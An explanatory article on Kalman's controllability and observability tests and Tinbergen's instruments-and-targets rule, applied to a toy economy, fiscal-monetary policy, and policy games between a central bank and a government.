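# Controllability and Observability of Social and Policy Systems

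## The two tests: whether inputs can move a system and measurements reveal it

Controllability and observability are properties of a mathematical model of something that changes over time. A model is controllable if its inputs can move it from any condition to any other in finite time. It is observable if the inputs and a finite record of measurements are enough to determine its exact condition. The engineer and mathematician Rudolf Kalman defined both properties around 1960, with machines such as aircraft and chemical reactors in mind. For linear models, the simplest class, testing for each property takes a few lines of arithmetic. Economists have since applied the tests to monetary and fiscal policy, and network scientists and modellers of public opinion have applied them to groups of people.

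A central bank sets an interest rate to influence inflation and output, neither of which it can set directly. It sees a price index every month but has no direct measure of how far output is above the economy's capacity. It therefore faces both questions: whether one interest rate can steer both inflation and output, and whether the price index alone can reveal how far output is above capacity.

### State, input and measurement

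The state, written x, is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how the modelled system will evolve. Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), asked for the smallest such list. For a thrown ball, the list needs both position and velocity, because a ball at a given height may be rising or falling. Given both, the ball's earlier path does not affect where it goes next.

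An input, u, is a quantity that someone can set from outside the model. Economists call it an instrument. A measurement, y, is a quantity that someone actually observes, such as a published statistic. The linear model ties the three together:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

A, B and C are matrices, or rectangular tables of fixed coefficients. A holds the effect of each state variable on each state variable one period later, B holds the effects of the inputs, and C gives the combinations of state variables that the measurements show. The number of state variables is n. "Linear" means that effects scale and add up, so a two-point rise in the interest rate has exactly twice the effect of a one-point rise, whether in a boom or a slump. No real economy is linear, and nonlinear systems need their own tests, but exact answers are easiest to get with linear models.

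A toy economy with two state variables is enough to show everything that follows:

g' = 0.8g − 0.5r

p' = 0.2g + 0.9p

A prime means "next period". The output gap g is the percentage by which production exceeds what the economy can sustain, p is inflation in percentage points above its normal rate, and r is the interest rate's deviation from neutral, the level that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. The coefficients are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates. Four fifths of any output gap carries over into the next period, and each percentage point of r lowers the next period's gap by half a point. The next period's p is nine tenths of its current value plus a fifth of the current output gap. The interest rate does not appear in the second line, so it can affect inflation only through output, one period after output responds.

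In matrix form A has the rows (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0.9), and B is the column (−0.5, 0).

### Can the input reach every state?

Suppose the system starts at rest, with x(0) = 0. Applying the model again and again gives

x(1) = Bu(0)

x(2) = ABu(0) + Bu(1)

x(3) = A²Bu(0) + ABu(1) + Bu(2)

and after n steps

x(n) = A^(n−1)Bu(0) + … + ABu(n−2) + Bu(n−1).

With a single input, each term is a fixed column of numbers multiplied by an amount the policymaker chooses. B is the immediate effect of one unit of input, AB is that effect one period later, A²B is the effect two periods later, and so on. The question is whether combinations of these columns can produce every possible state.

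Rank answers it. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its columns span. Take the columns (1, 2) and (2, 4): the second is just twice the first, every mixture of them lies on one line, and the rank is 1. Change the second column to (2, 5) and mixtures of the two fill the whole plane, so the rank is 2. Placing the columns of the control problem side by side gives the controllability matrix

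K = [B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B]

and the system is controllable exactly when K has rank n. A different starting point changes nothing. Left alone, the system would drift from x(0) to Aⁿx(0), and the inputs have only to supply the difference between that and the destination.

The test stops at the power n−1 because A^nB and later columns cannot give a policymaker a new direction. Żak (2010), in *Controllability and Observability of LTI Systems*, proves this with a short argument. Suppose that at some step the new columns are only mixtures of the earlier ones. Multiplying everything by A shows that the next columns are mixtures of the earlier ones too, so no later step can add a direction. The rank must therefore grow by at least one at every step until it stops for good, and since there are only n directions, it stops growing after at most n steps.

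In the toy economy, AB is the column (−0.4, −0.1), so K has the rows (−0.5, −0.4) and (0, −0.1). Neither column of K is a multiple of the other, so K has rank 2, and the interest rate alone can bring output and inflation to any pair of values in two periods. A third period would add the column A²B = (−0.32, −0.17), which equals 1.7AB − 0.72B, so it adds no new direction.

Suppose the central bank starts from zero and aims for an output gap of 1 and inflation of 1 in period 2. Only the first period's rate can affect inflation by then, with a coefficient of −0.1, so the bank has to set r = −10 in the first period. That alone would leave the output gap at 4 in period 2, so the bank needs r = +6 in the second period to bring it down to 1.

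| Period | Output gap g | Inflation p | Interest rate r set in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | +6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | |

No central bank would set its rate ten points below neutral and then six points above, with a five-percent boom in between, to raise inflation by one point. The system still passes the test because rank depends only on the directions in which inputs can move it, not on the size of the inputs. With more time, smaller rate changes are enough. Over three periods, settings of −3.7, −3.7 and +3.3 lead to the same place. Friedland describes the same trade-off for continuous-time systems in the textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability*. A controllable system can reach any state in as short a time as one likes, provided the input can be as large as one likes.

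Limits on the input restrict where even a controllable system can be moved. Kalman's 1960 paper covers the case of an input that cannot exceed a fixed size. If the system's own motion does not grow, a limited input can still eventually bring every state back to zero. In directions where the motion does grow, it can do so only from a bounded region. Moving from zero to a distant state is harder. A bank that keeps r within two points of neutral can never push the toy economy's output gap from zero to 5. Being able to reach a target also does not mean the bank can hold it. From (1, 1), inflation moves to 1.1 in the next period whatever the bank does, so holding a target needs a separate analysis.

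Kalman's original definition required only that inputs be able to bring every state to zero, which is sometimes easier than reaching every state. Żak's example is a two-variable system that falls to zero by itself within two periods, so it meets the weaker requirement even though its input can reach only the states on a single line. The two definitions agree whenever A is invertible, as it is in the toy economy. Invertibility means that one can calculate this period's state from the next period's state and the input.

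The preference for zero comes from the problem Kalman was working on. *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (Kalman, 1968) traces the idea to engineering research of the early 1950s on bringing a machine to rest in the shortest possible time. A controller that acts at fixed intervals can remove an error completely in finitely many steps, which engineers call dead-beat control. For the toy economy, the dead-beat rule is r = 3.4g + 8.1p. From (1, 1), the rule sets the rate at +11.5 and then at −7.9, and both variables are exactly zero after two periods.

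By 1957 Kalman had seen that finding such a rule means writing the state as a combination of a particular sequence of columns, and that success depends on whether the first n columns are independent. He first tried to show that they almost always are. In 1959 he instead made the condition the definition of a property that a system may have or lack. The Soviet mathematician Revaz Gamkrelidze had published the same condition for a single input in 1957. By Kalman's account, Gamkrelidze came very close to an explicit definition, but his later work on several inputs used a stricter condition, as a technical assumption for one kind of optimization problem.

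### Can the measurements reveal the state?

Someone who knows the inputs can calculate their effect on the measurements and subtract it, so it is enough to consider a system without inputs. Its measurements are then

y(0) = Cx(0), y(1) = CAx(0), …, y(n−1) = CA^(n−1)x(0).

These are simultaneous equations for the n unknown numbers in x(0). Stacking the rows C, CA, …, CA^(n−1) gives the observability matrix O, and the equations have a unique solution exactly when O has rank n. Measurements after the nth add no independent equation, by the same argument that limits K. Once x(0) is known, the model determines every later state.

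Suppose a statistical office publishes inflation and nothing else. Then C is the row (0, 1) and CA is the row (0.2, 0.9). The two are independent, O has rank 2, and two consecutive inflation figures reveal the output gap that nobody measured:

g(0) = 5 × [p(1) − 0.9p(0)].

If inflation is 2 in both periods, the output gap in the first must have been 1, because without it inflation would have fallen to 1.8. This calculation multiplies any error in the second inflation figure by 5, so an error of 0.1 shifts the inferred output gap by half a point. Here too, the rank test works with exact numbers and ignores size.

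With data on the output gap alone, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0), which lie in the same direction, so the rank is 1. Inflation has no effect on output in this model, so an economy with inflation at 0 and another with inflation at 10 could produce identical output figures, however long the series.

Transposing a matrix means turning its rows into columns, which leaves its rank unchanged. The transpose of O is the controllability matrix of a second system, called the dual. The dual has the transpose of A in place of A and the transpose of C in place of B. A system is therefore observable if and only if its dual is controllable. Kalman called this the principle of duality. He found it while studying how to separate a signal from noise, a problem that the principle turned into one of regulation. Because of duality, each theorem about control has a matching theorem about measurement, and the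 same computer routine can run both tests.

Transposing A also reverses the direction of every influence in the model, which suggests placing inputs upstream and measurements downstream. In the toy economy, effects flow from output to inflation, so an input that acts on output reaches both variables, and a measurement of inflation reflects both. The central bank is well placed on both counts. An instrument that acted only on inflation, such as a price subsidy, would leave output unchanged. A path of influence from the input to every variable is necessary for controllability but not sufficient, as the case of two regions below will show.

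### Testing one mode at a time

An equivalent test looks at the system's modes. A mode is a combination of state variables that, without input, simply multiplies by a fixed number each period. The number is called an eigenvalue of A, and the coefficients of the combination form an eigenvector. The toy economy has two modes. One is the output gap itself, with the eigenvalue 0.8. The other is the combination 2g + p, because

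2g' + p' = 0.9(2g + p) − r.

The interest rate enters both combinations, with a coefficient of −0.5 in the first and −1 in the second. If either coefficient had been zero, the bank could not have influenced that combination. Gilbert (1963) based his definitions on this idea in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*. If all the eigenvalues differ, a system is controllable when every mode responds to at least one input and observable when every mode affects at least one measurement.

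The Popov-Belevitch-Hautus test also covers repeated eigenvalues. A system is uncontrollable exactly when some nonzero row q satisfies qA = λq for some number λ and qB = 0. The proof in one direction is short. If such a q exists, then qAB = λqB = 0, qA²B = 0, and so on, so q is perpendicular to every column of K and the columns cannot span the whole space. A system is observable exactly when no nonzero column v satisfies both Av = λv and Cv = 0 for any number λ. With output data alone, the column (0, 1) satisfies both. It represents a burst of inflation with no output gap, which fades by a tenth each period and never appears in the data.

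Either test works for two variables. When a system fails, the mode test is more informative because it identifies the combination of variables that inputs cannot move and how fast that combination changes on its own. The rank of K also becomes hard to compute in large systems. Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, warn that K contains coefficients raised to very high powers, which makes the calculated rank sensitive to rounding. In a network of 100 variables, a coefficient of 0.8 may appear as 0.8⁹⁹, or about 0.00000000025, and whether the computer treats that as zero can determine whether the system passes the test.

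Repeated eigenvalues matter more in policy than they may seem to. Gilbert considers two identical systems that receive the same input. An economic example is two regions that share one central bank, where each region's output gap follows g' = 0.8g − 0.5r. The bank can bring either region alone to any output gap. But subtracting one equation from the other eliminates r, so the difference between the regions shrinks by a fifth each period whatever the interest rate. The columns of K are (−0.5, −0.5) and (−0.4, −0.4), so the rank is 1.

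If the second region is slightly less persistent, with 0.7 in place of 0.8, the rank rises to 2 and the bank can formally steer the two regions independently. But to bring the first region to 1 and the second to 0 in two periods, it would have to set r at −20 and then at +14. The system passes the test only narrowly, and measuring how narrowly requires tools other than rank.

### Parts that no input moves or no measurement shows

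When K has rank k smaller than n, a change of variables splits the system into two parts. The first k new variables form a controllable system of their own. The remaining n − k are not affected by the input or the first group, though they may affect the first group. For the two identical regions, the new variables are the average output gap and the difference between the two gaps, and the bank controls only the average.

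Splitting the system by what the measurements reveal, as well as by what the inputs can move, gives up to four parts: controllable and observable, controllable only, observable only, and neither. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) proved that every linear system divides this way, and that the response of a system at rest to its inputs depends only on the part that is both controllable and observable. Friedland illustrates this with four interlocking equations in which every variable affects others. In suitable coordinates, the equations separate into one variable of each type, and the relation between input and measurement depends only on the variable that is both controllable and observable.

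Engineers of the 1950s mostly described a machine by its transfer function, a formula that links input to output directly and leaves out the state. To steady an unstable machine, they might add a device whose formula cancelled the unstable term. They knew that real hardware could never cancel it perfectly, but Kalman's analysis, as Friedland recounts it, showed that the method would fail even if the cancellation were perfect. The unstable motion would remain, and either the input would no longer affect it or the output would no longer show it. Gilbert speaks of hidden instabilities and warns that a variable growing undetected may eventually damage the machine.

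An economist who fits a model only to instrument settings and the responses to them can make the same mistake. With output data alone, the single equation g' = 0.8g − 0.5r would fit the toy economy perfectly, and the economist would have no evidence from the fit that inflation exists.

Some models fail the test because they include redundant state variables. Friedland notes that engineers facing an unfamiliar process often write equations for everything they can, end up with more state variables than they need, and that this always produces an uncontrollable model. For example, if we add an index equal to g + p to the toy economy as a third state variable, n rises to 3 but the rank of K stays at 2, so the test fails. The bank can't move the index independently of g and p, but it has as much power over the economy as before. It is therefore worth checking for redundant state variables before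 drawing conclusions from a failed test.

A genuine failure of controllability may still be tolerable if the uncontrollable part dies out by itself, in which case engineers call the system stabilizable. In a model that moves in periods, a mode dies out when its eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1. The two identical regions meet this condition because the difference between them shrinks to 0.8 of itself each period, halving in a little over three periods. If the factor were 1.05, even a tiny disturbance would make the regions drift apart without limit, and no interest rate policy could stop it. Friedland writes that a control engineer can often safely ignore an uncontrollable part that is stable. Whether that is safe in a society depends on how long a period lasts. If a period is a year, a regional slump takes about three years to halve and does harm in the meantime.

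The corresponding property for measurement is detectability, which requires any part of the system's state that cannot be inferred from the data to die out by itself. A forecaster who sees only the output gap might guess the starting level of inflation wrongly and run the model forward. The error shrinks by a tenth each period and halves in about seven, so the forecast eventually becomes usable even though no measurement corrects it. If inflation carried over in full, with a coefficient of 1 instead of 0.9, the original error would remain in every later forecast.

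## Describing a policy system by its states, inputs and measurements

The rank tests take the matrices A, B and C as given. In a policy problem, an analyst first has to build them by deciding which variables carry the effects of the past forward, which ones somebody can set, what the statistics measure and what to treat as an outside disturbance. Different reasonable decisions about the same economy can change whether the resulting model passes the tests.

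### Turning lags into state variables

Few policies take effect immediately. Suppose that in the toy economy a change in the interest rate takes an extra period to reach output, so that g' equals 0.8g minus half of last period's rate. The output gap and inflation are then no longer a complete state, because two economies with the same g and p but different rates last period will have different output gaps next period. We can fix this by adding last period's rate, m, as a third state variable with the equation m' = r. This makes the model first-order again, meaning that each period depends only on the one before. In the order (g, p, m), the columns of K are (0, 0, 1), (−0.5, 0, 0) and (−0.4, −0.1, 0). The rank is 3, so the economy is still controllable, but the bank now needs three periods instead of two to reach a target. Each further period of delay adds another state variable.

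Preston (1972), in *Controllability and Optimality in Economic Stabilisation Theory*, does the same for a well-known model in continuous time, where the rank tests are unchanged. The model comes from A. W. Phillips, the engineer turned economist after whom the Phillips curve is named. Write Y for output and G for government spending, both as deviations from their desired levels. Total demand is

(1 − s)Y + v·dY/dt + G

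where s is the share of extra income that people save and v, the accelerator, is the amount that firms invest per unit of output growth. Producers adjust output towards demand gradually, at the rate dY/dt = a × (demand − Y), which gives an average lag of 1/a. Putting the first expression into the second and collecting the growth terms leaves

dY/dt = w(G − sY), with w = 1/(1/a − v).

For illustration, take s = 0.25, v = 0.5 and a supply lag of one year. Then w = 2 and dY/dt = −0.5Y + 2G.

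Government spending has a lag of its own. If u is the spending that policymakers call for and actual spending follows with an average delay of three months, then dG/dt = 4(u − G). With (Y, G) as the state, B is the column (0, 4) and AB is (8, −16), so K has rank 2. Preston also derives a version that leaves out G. Differentiating the output equation and substituting for G gives one second-order equation, and naming the growth rate V = dY/dt splits it into two first-order ones:

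dY/dt = V

dV/dt = −2Y − 4.5V + 8u

The columns of K are now (0, 8) and (8, −36), and the rank is again 2. Both versions describe the same economy. A change of variables of this kind never alters the rank, so an analyst can use whichever variables are easier to measure.

Preston finds that the spending lag never removes controllability in this model. But the lag changes the best policy, which has to respond to the growth of output as well as its level. The response to growth shrinks toward zero as the lag shortens.

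If the accelerator v is larger than the supply lag, w becomes negative and output diverges from equilibrium on its own. The equation then also implies, implausibly, that extra government spending reduces output growth, but K still has full rank.

### Who sets the inputs, and what the statistics show

A central bank sets an overnight rate, but firms respond to the rates that commercial banks charge them. Preston distinguishes the proximate instrument, which policymakers set directly, from the ultimate instrument, which acts on the economy and lags behind the proximate one. A model that uses the lending rate as its input omits this lag and assumes that the central bank can set what commercial banks charge.

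A mistake about who sets a variable can make a system look far easier to steer than it is. If we add wage growth to the toy economy's inflation equation and treat it as a second input, the policymaker in the model can reach any combination of output and inflation in one period instead of two. But unions and employers set wages, so unless the government can impose wage controls, wage growth belongs among the states or the disturbances. The same is true of prices that an AI system sets by its own rules, unless someone can override them.

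Some policies are hard to write as inputs. Manzoor (2017), in *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance*, models people who draw on a shared natural resource and asks how education could be represented as a control variable. This would require units and a justified way of assigning numbers, and Manzoor has neither. Education and taxation may be able to bring the population to different sets of states, but a controllability test could show which only after education has been quantified. Manzoor's models also assume that decision-makers can observe the whole state, including attitudes and social influences that no existing sensor records.

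How often a statistic is published also affects what can be learned from it. Suppose employment is the sum of a steady level and a seasonal part that changes sign every half-year. The average of two consecutive half-yearly figures is the steady level, and the rest of each figure is seasonal. Annual figures always fall in the same season, so the two parts can't be separated however many years of data there are.

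Influences on the system that are neither states nor inputs go into a disturbance term on the right-hand side of the equations. This works well for one-off shocks. A disturbance that persists, such as an oil price that starts above its normal level and closes 30 percent of the gap each period, helps to predict the future and so qualifies as a state variable. Adding the oil price as a state makes the model fail the controllability test, because no domestic instrument affects the world oil price. The policymaker still has as much power as before, and can now predict part of what used to be a surprise. Preston notes that the type of disturbance affects policy design too. When a shift is lasting, policy also has to respond to the sum of past errors.

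All these choices leave A fixed. Preston states this assumption explicitly, but it fails when people change their behaviour because the policy rule has changed.

### Fixed totals and averages

Take a workforce of constant size with e people employed and j jobless, and a hiring scheme that moves u people from the second group to the first:

e' = 0.95e + 0.3j + u

j' = 0.05e + 0.7j − u

B is (1, −1) and AB is (0.65, −0.65), so K has rank 1 and the system is not controllable. The scheme cannot change e + j, the size of the workforce. Nobody expected a hiring scheme to do that, so the failure is less serious than it looks by the mode test, where the total has the eigenvalue 1 and never dies out. If N is the fixed total, replacing j with N − e leaves a single equation, e' = 0.65e + 0.3N + u, which is controllable.

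Accounting identities have the same effect. The financial balances of the private sector, the government and the rest of the world must sum to zero, so in a model with all three as state variables, no policy can change their sum. Other combinations that policy cannot affect can be harder to spot. Gilbert constructs two linked subsystems where the input can move each one but has no effect on how their sum changes over time.

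Averaging has the opposite effect and can hide a real failure. A national model of the two identical regions under one central bank, with the average output gap as its only state variable, passes the test because it omits the difference between the regions' gaps, which the bank cannot control. When the regions are not identical, the average is not even a proper state, because its next value depends on how the gap is split between them. If one region keeps 0.8 of its gap each period and the other keeps 0.7, an average gap of 1 shrinks to 0.8 when it comes entirely from the first region and to 0.7 when it comes entirely from the second.

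Manzoor shows that a model of many consumers can be reduced to a model of a few groups, with equations of the same form, if each group is tightly knit and its members are alike. One of the thesis's main findings is that when two groups differed in environmental concern, the more concerned group tended to consume less and so subsidize the other's consumption. A model that combined such groups into a single average consumer could not represent this free-riding.

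A British dispute of the 1970s was partly about which kinds of spending to combine in one variable. Budd's *The Debate on Fine-Tuning* (1975) recounts how the economist Wynne Godley and colleagues told a parliamentary committee that official forecasters were wrong to treat company spending separately from household spending. They found a stable relation for the private sector as a whole, in which an extra 100 of company income raised total private spending by 95 within two years. They inferred that the private sector was stable and that government policy had been the main source of instability. Budd objected that the equation excluded firms' stockbuilding, one of the most volatile kinds of spending. Whether the economy seemed to need steering therefore depended heavily on what the total included.

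### What a record of past policy can identify

Analysts usually estimate at least some of the coefficients from past policy and its results. Kalman divides a linear system into four parts, and only the part that is both controllable and observable affects the response of a system that starts at rest. This limits what analysts can learn from past results. Gilbert explains how to derive a set of state equations from such a response. Analysts can find the smallest number of state variables that reproduces the response, but the choice of variables is not unique, and the response gives no information about the other three parts.

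In the toy economy, a record of interest rates and inflation obeys

p(t+2) = 1.7p(t+1) − 0.72p(t) − 0.1r(t)

and however long the record, these three coefficients are all it can supply. The first two are the sum and the product of 0.8 and 0.9, so an economist cannot tell from the record whether output or inflation is the more persistent. The third is 0.2 × −0.5. An economy in which the interest rate has half the effect on output, and output twice the effect on inflation, would produce the same record, with output gaps half as large. To infer the size of the unmeasured output gap from inflation, as the observability test promises, an economist therefore needs coefficients from somewhere else.

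Kalman calls a model irreducible if it has no more state variables than the response requires. Such a model always passes the tests for controllability and observability, but this is no evidence that the whole economy is controllable, because the model leaves out anything that past instruments could not move. Real economies are never at rest, so shocks do move the uncontrollable parts, and some of that movement reaches the statistics. In Gilbert's scheme it appears as a disturbance added to the measured output, which an economist may well take for noise.

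The effect of interest rates is harder to estimate when a central bank has faithfully followed one rule. Suppose it always set r = g. Output then follows g' = 0.3g, which fits the true coefficients of 0.8 on g and −0.5 on r, but fits equally well an economy where the coefficients are 0.3 and 0 and the interest rate has no effect.

When an estimated model fails the controllability test, Preston asks whether the fault lies in the estimation or in the economy itself, but leaves it to others to design a test that distinguishes the two. Preston thinks some persistent policy failures may come from parts of the economy that policy instruments do not reach, as well as from poor data or lack of expertise.

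### From Tustin to the Federal Reserve

Economic uses of control theory are older than Kalman's definitions. Neck, in *The Contribution of Control Theory to the Analysis of Economic Policy* (2008), dates the first attempt to 1953, when the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin drew macroeconomic models as block diagrams and applied the theory of automatic regulation to them. Phillips followed in 1954 and 1957 and found that seemingly sensible stabilization policies could make even simple models unstable. Both men worked by trial and error, which is impractical in large models.

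Optimal control replaced trial and error with calculation. The analyst defines a loss function, usually based on the squared deviations of targets and instruments from their ideal paths, and computes the inputs that minimize it. Robert Pindyck did this in 1973 with a small quarterly model of the US economy after the Korean War. Neck considers the method more systematic than simulating one policy after another, but points out that squaring the deviations penalizes an overshoot as heavily as an equal shortfall. It is doubtful whether a country can overshoot full employment. From September 1972, staff at the Federal Reserve Board used such methods to prepare recommendations on the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. Neck does not report what policymakers did with them.

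Control theory, which *Business Week* described in May 1973 as a potential "mathematical supertool", could be difficult to compute with. Preston's first program for a model with four state variables gave smooth paths for about six time units and then broke down. Income's deviation started at 1 and fell below 0.1, but by time 8 it had reached 792. The calculation combined numbers of such different sizes that rounding wiped out the smaller ones, so Preston had to develop another algorithm.

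Britain had five major fiscal packages between the spring budgets of 1973 and 1975. Budd thought that optimal control could make the argument over such "fine-tuning" more precise by forcing both sides to state their objectives and how uncertain they were, though the technical problems were "massive". Even a stable economy might return to equilibrium too slowly, in which case policy could speed it up. But if firms and households knew as much as the government, they would adjust to shocks themselves, and the case for intervention would be much weaker.

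That line of criticism prevailed. Robert Lucas's critique of policy evaluation appeared in 1976. A year later Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that an optimal plan may stop being optimal once people have acted on it, which gives the policymaker a reason to abandon it. By 1985 the economist David Currie was asking whether control theory and economic policy were a "failed partnership". Work continued, however, and in 1992 Neck and Josef Matulka published an algorithm for nonlinear models with uncertain coefficients, which researchers later applied to Austria and Slovenia.

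### Why engineering methods transferred only partly

Engineers can redesign a machine, but economists usually cannot change how households respond to income or how firms respond to demand. Neck allows some exceptions, such as a government reorganizing its communications to get information sooner or coordinating its departments to decide faster. The engineering method that did transfer to economics was adding a feedback loop, as Phillips did when he made government spending respond to output.

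Neck's main objection is that control theory assumes a single decision-maker who stands outside the system and has a single objective. In an economy, the government, the central bank, unions and employers' associations have their own objectives, and all are part of the system. Control theorists have studied systems with several controllers who have different information, but these controllers still share one objective. Neck accepts this as a description of government departments, but not of unions or an independent central bank. He is less troubled by the proof in social choice theory that individual preferences do not always combine into a consistent social ranking, because an elected government can pursue its own objectives during its term.

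When two policymakers have different objectives, both can end up worse off than necessary. Suppose the toy economy starts at zero and the government can add spending f, so that next period's output gap is f − 0.5r. The bank wants a gap of 0 and the government wants 2. The bank's loss is the squared gap plus (r/2)², and the government's is the squared distance of the gap from 2 plus f². If each makes its best choice given the other's, r and f both equal 4/3 and the gap is 2/3. Spending of 2/3 with the interest rate at neutral would have produced the same gap with a smaller loss for both.

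Neck therefore argues for dynamic game theory, in which several decision-makers, each with an objective, act over time. The analyst looks for an equilibrium in which none of them gains by changing plans alone. Optimal control is the special case with one player. Games can also handle the problem that Kydland and Prescott raised, because the public's expectations of policy become part of the model. Neck concedes that such a theory would explain what policymakers do but no longer prescribe what they should do. A rank test that pools every instrument in one matrix B shows only what the players could reach if they agreed on a target.

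## Counting instruments against targets: Tinbergen's rule

Economists had a test of what policy can achieve some years before Kalman published his controllability test. Jan Tinbergen, who had built early statistical models of the Dutch and US economies, became the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau in 1945. He then worked out under what conditions a government can hit several numerical targets at once (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, 2011, *The theory of economic policy*). His test leaves out time. The targets pass if some setting of the instruments is consistent with them once the economy has settled.

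A forecaster takes the instruments as known and solves the model for the outcomes. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, swapped the two, so that the policymaker fixes the outcomes and solves for the instruments. In symbols,

z = Mu + d

where z is the list of targets, u the list of instruments, M the table of each instrument's effect on each target, and d the values the targets would take if every instrument stayed at zero. To reach the chosen values z*, the policymaker has to solve Mu = z* − d.

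N targets give N equations. These have a solution for every possible z* only if the columns of M span all N dimensions. That requires N independent columns, and therefore at least N instruments. This is Tinbergen's rule, a rank condition like the one on K but applied to a single matrix of effects.

### Two instruments, two targets

Suppose a government has targets for employment and inflation. A unit of public spending raises employment by 2 and inflation by 1, so its effects are (2, 1). A unit cut in payroll tax makes hiring cheaper, raising employment by 1 and lowering inflation by 1, so its effects are (1, −1). If the government wants to change employment by z₁ and inflation by z₂, it has to solve

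2u₁ + u₂ = z₁

u₁ − u₂ = z₂

which gives u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/3 and u₂ = (z₁ − 2z₂)/3. To raise employment by 3 and leave inflation alone, it uses one unit of each. To lower inflation by 1 and leave employment alone, it reduces spending by a third of a unit and cuts the tax by two thirds.

Each of these goals requires both instruments. Having one ministry use spending to manage jobs and another use the tax to manage prices works well only when each instrument affects only its own target.

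If an instrument with effects (4, 2) replaces the tax cut as the second instrument, there are still two instruments and two targets, but one unit of the second has the same effect as two units of the first. Every mixture changes employment by twice as much as inflation, so M has rank 1 and no policy can raise employment by 3 while leaving inflation unchanged. If the government wants (4, 2), many policies achieve it, such as two units of the first instrument, one of the second, or one of the first and half of the second.

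Tobin (1990) argued in *On the theory of macroeconomic policy* that fiscal and monetary policy, the two standard instruments for managing demand, have proportional effects on employment and prices, apart from small and temporary effects through exchange rates. Together they therefore cannot deliver both full employment and stable prices. They do differ in how they divide output between investment and consumption, so a government could use them to hit two targets, the level of demand and the share of investment, but these are not the two that governments usually care about most.

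If the second instrument's effects were (4, 2.1), M would have rank 2, and there would be enough independent instruments for the two targets. Raising employment by 3 with no inflation would then require 31.5 units of the first instrument and −15 of the second. If the solution requires a cut in nominal wages that no employer can make, the government can no longer use the wage as an instrument and must find another or give up a target.

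### Trading targets off

When there are too few instruments to hit every target exactly, a policymaker can define a loss function that measures how bad each miss would be, then minimize it, as in optimal control. The Dutch economist Henri Theil developed this flexible-target approach in the 1950s and 1960s.

A government that has the two proportional instruments and wants (3, 0) can reach only pairs of the form (2s, s). If it minimizes the sum of the squared misses, it chooses s = 1.2, which raises employment by 2.4 and inflation by 1.2. If it counts a squared miss on inflation four times as heavily, it chooses s = 0.75, which raises employment by 1.5 and inflation by 0.75. It misses both targets either way, and the weights determine by how much. Ragnar Frisch, the Norwegian economist who had earlier proposed maximizing a social preference function, wanted to find such weights by interviewing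 policymakers.

Flexible targets are attractive because a solution exists for any number of instruments, but they don't change which outcomes the instruments can reach. Preston sees them as a way out of the policymaker's dilemma when static control fails, and notes that even Tinbergen took fixed targets to represent some unstated preference.

### Preston's dynamic version

Tinbergen's equations describe an economy at rest, but stabilization policy deals mostly with economies that are changing. The economist John Culbertson doubted that the framework had any clear use in dynamic analysis, where each variable follows a path over time instead of taking one value. Preston set out to answer him in a 1972 thesis and took up the subject in a 1974 journal article, *A Dynamic Generalization of Tinbergen's Theory of Policy*.

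In the thesis, the policymaker first chooses an equilibrium that satisfies the static equations. With every variable restated as its distance from that equilibrium, the remaining problem is whether the instruments can bring all the distances to zero by a chosen date. This is again a fixed-target problem, with K in place of M. By Preston's theorem, it has a solution for every starting point exactly when K has rank n.

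The first block of K is B. If there are as many independent instruments as state variables, B alone has rank n, and adding the columns AB, A²B, … cannot lower the rank. A system that passes Tinbergen's test therefore passes the dynamic one, whatever A contains. The reverse is also true when the numbers of instruments and state variables are equal.

An economy can be controllable even if it has fewer instruments than targets and so fails Tinbergen's rule. The toy economy, with its single interest rate, is an example. Holding the rate at r eventually brings the output gap to −2.5r and inflation to −5r, so a constant rate can sustain only those pairs in which inflation is twice the output gap. The economy is still controllable because rates set in two successive periods have independent effects, and together they can bring the output gap and inflation to any pair of values.

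The bank can combine the two results by first picking a point on the line of sustainable pairs, say an output gap of 0.5 and inflation of 1. Starting from zero, rates of −10 and then +7 take the economy there in two periods, and a constant rate of −0.2 keeps it there. In Preston's framework, a government can also leave some of the instruments that define the equilibrium at their long-run settings during the adjustment and vary only the others.

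According to Preston, economists had not asked the question earlier because Phillips and others mostly studied one target and one instrument linked by a chain of lags, and models of that form always pass the test.

Models with several targets can fail to be controllable. Preston considers a country that wants both internal and external balance but has one instrument, which acts directly on only one of them. If, for example, the instrument acted on employment and the trade balance did not respond to employment, a trade deficit would shrink or grow regardless of policy. Even if it shrank, no policy could bring it to zero in finite time. Preston interprets such a failure as a part of the economy "insulated both directly and indirectly from policy", and the remedy, where there is one, is to develop a new instrument that affects that part. Preston is more concerned than control engineers about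 uncontrollable parts that are stable, because dissatisfaction with how slowly an economy adjusts is a main reason for having a stabilization policy.

Some dynamic systems still require as many instruments as targets. Preston shows that no single instrument can control a system in which two separate modes have the same eigenvalue, as in the two identical regions under one central bank. With three identical regions that do not affect each other, AB is a multiple of B, so acting over more periods does not let the authorities reach any more states, and they need three independent instruments.

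So Culbertson was wrong that Tinbergen's analysis has no dynamic use. But Preston's answer is complete only when there are as many instruments as state variables, which is rare in realistic models. With fewer instruments, counting them isn't enough to determine whether the system is controllable, and the analyst has to know A. This is roughly what one would expect if time patterns matter as much as Culbertson thought.

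### When several policymakers have instruments

Both tests assume one policymaker. In the earlier game between a central bank and a government, the output gap is f − 0.5r. The bank wants it to be 0 and the government wants it to be 2, and each incurs a penalty for using its own instrument. In *Policy Games, Policy Neutrality and Tinbergen Controllability Under Rational Expectations*, Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella (2008) treat such a penalty as an extra target: keeping the instrument near zero. Each player then has two targets and one instrument. Without the penalties, each would have one instrument for one target, which is enough.

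| Who bears a cost for using an instrument | Interest rate r | Spending f | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Government only | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Bank only | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Neither | no equilibrium | no equilibrium | no equilibrium |

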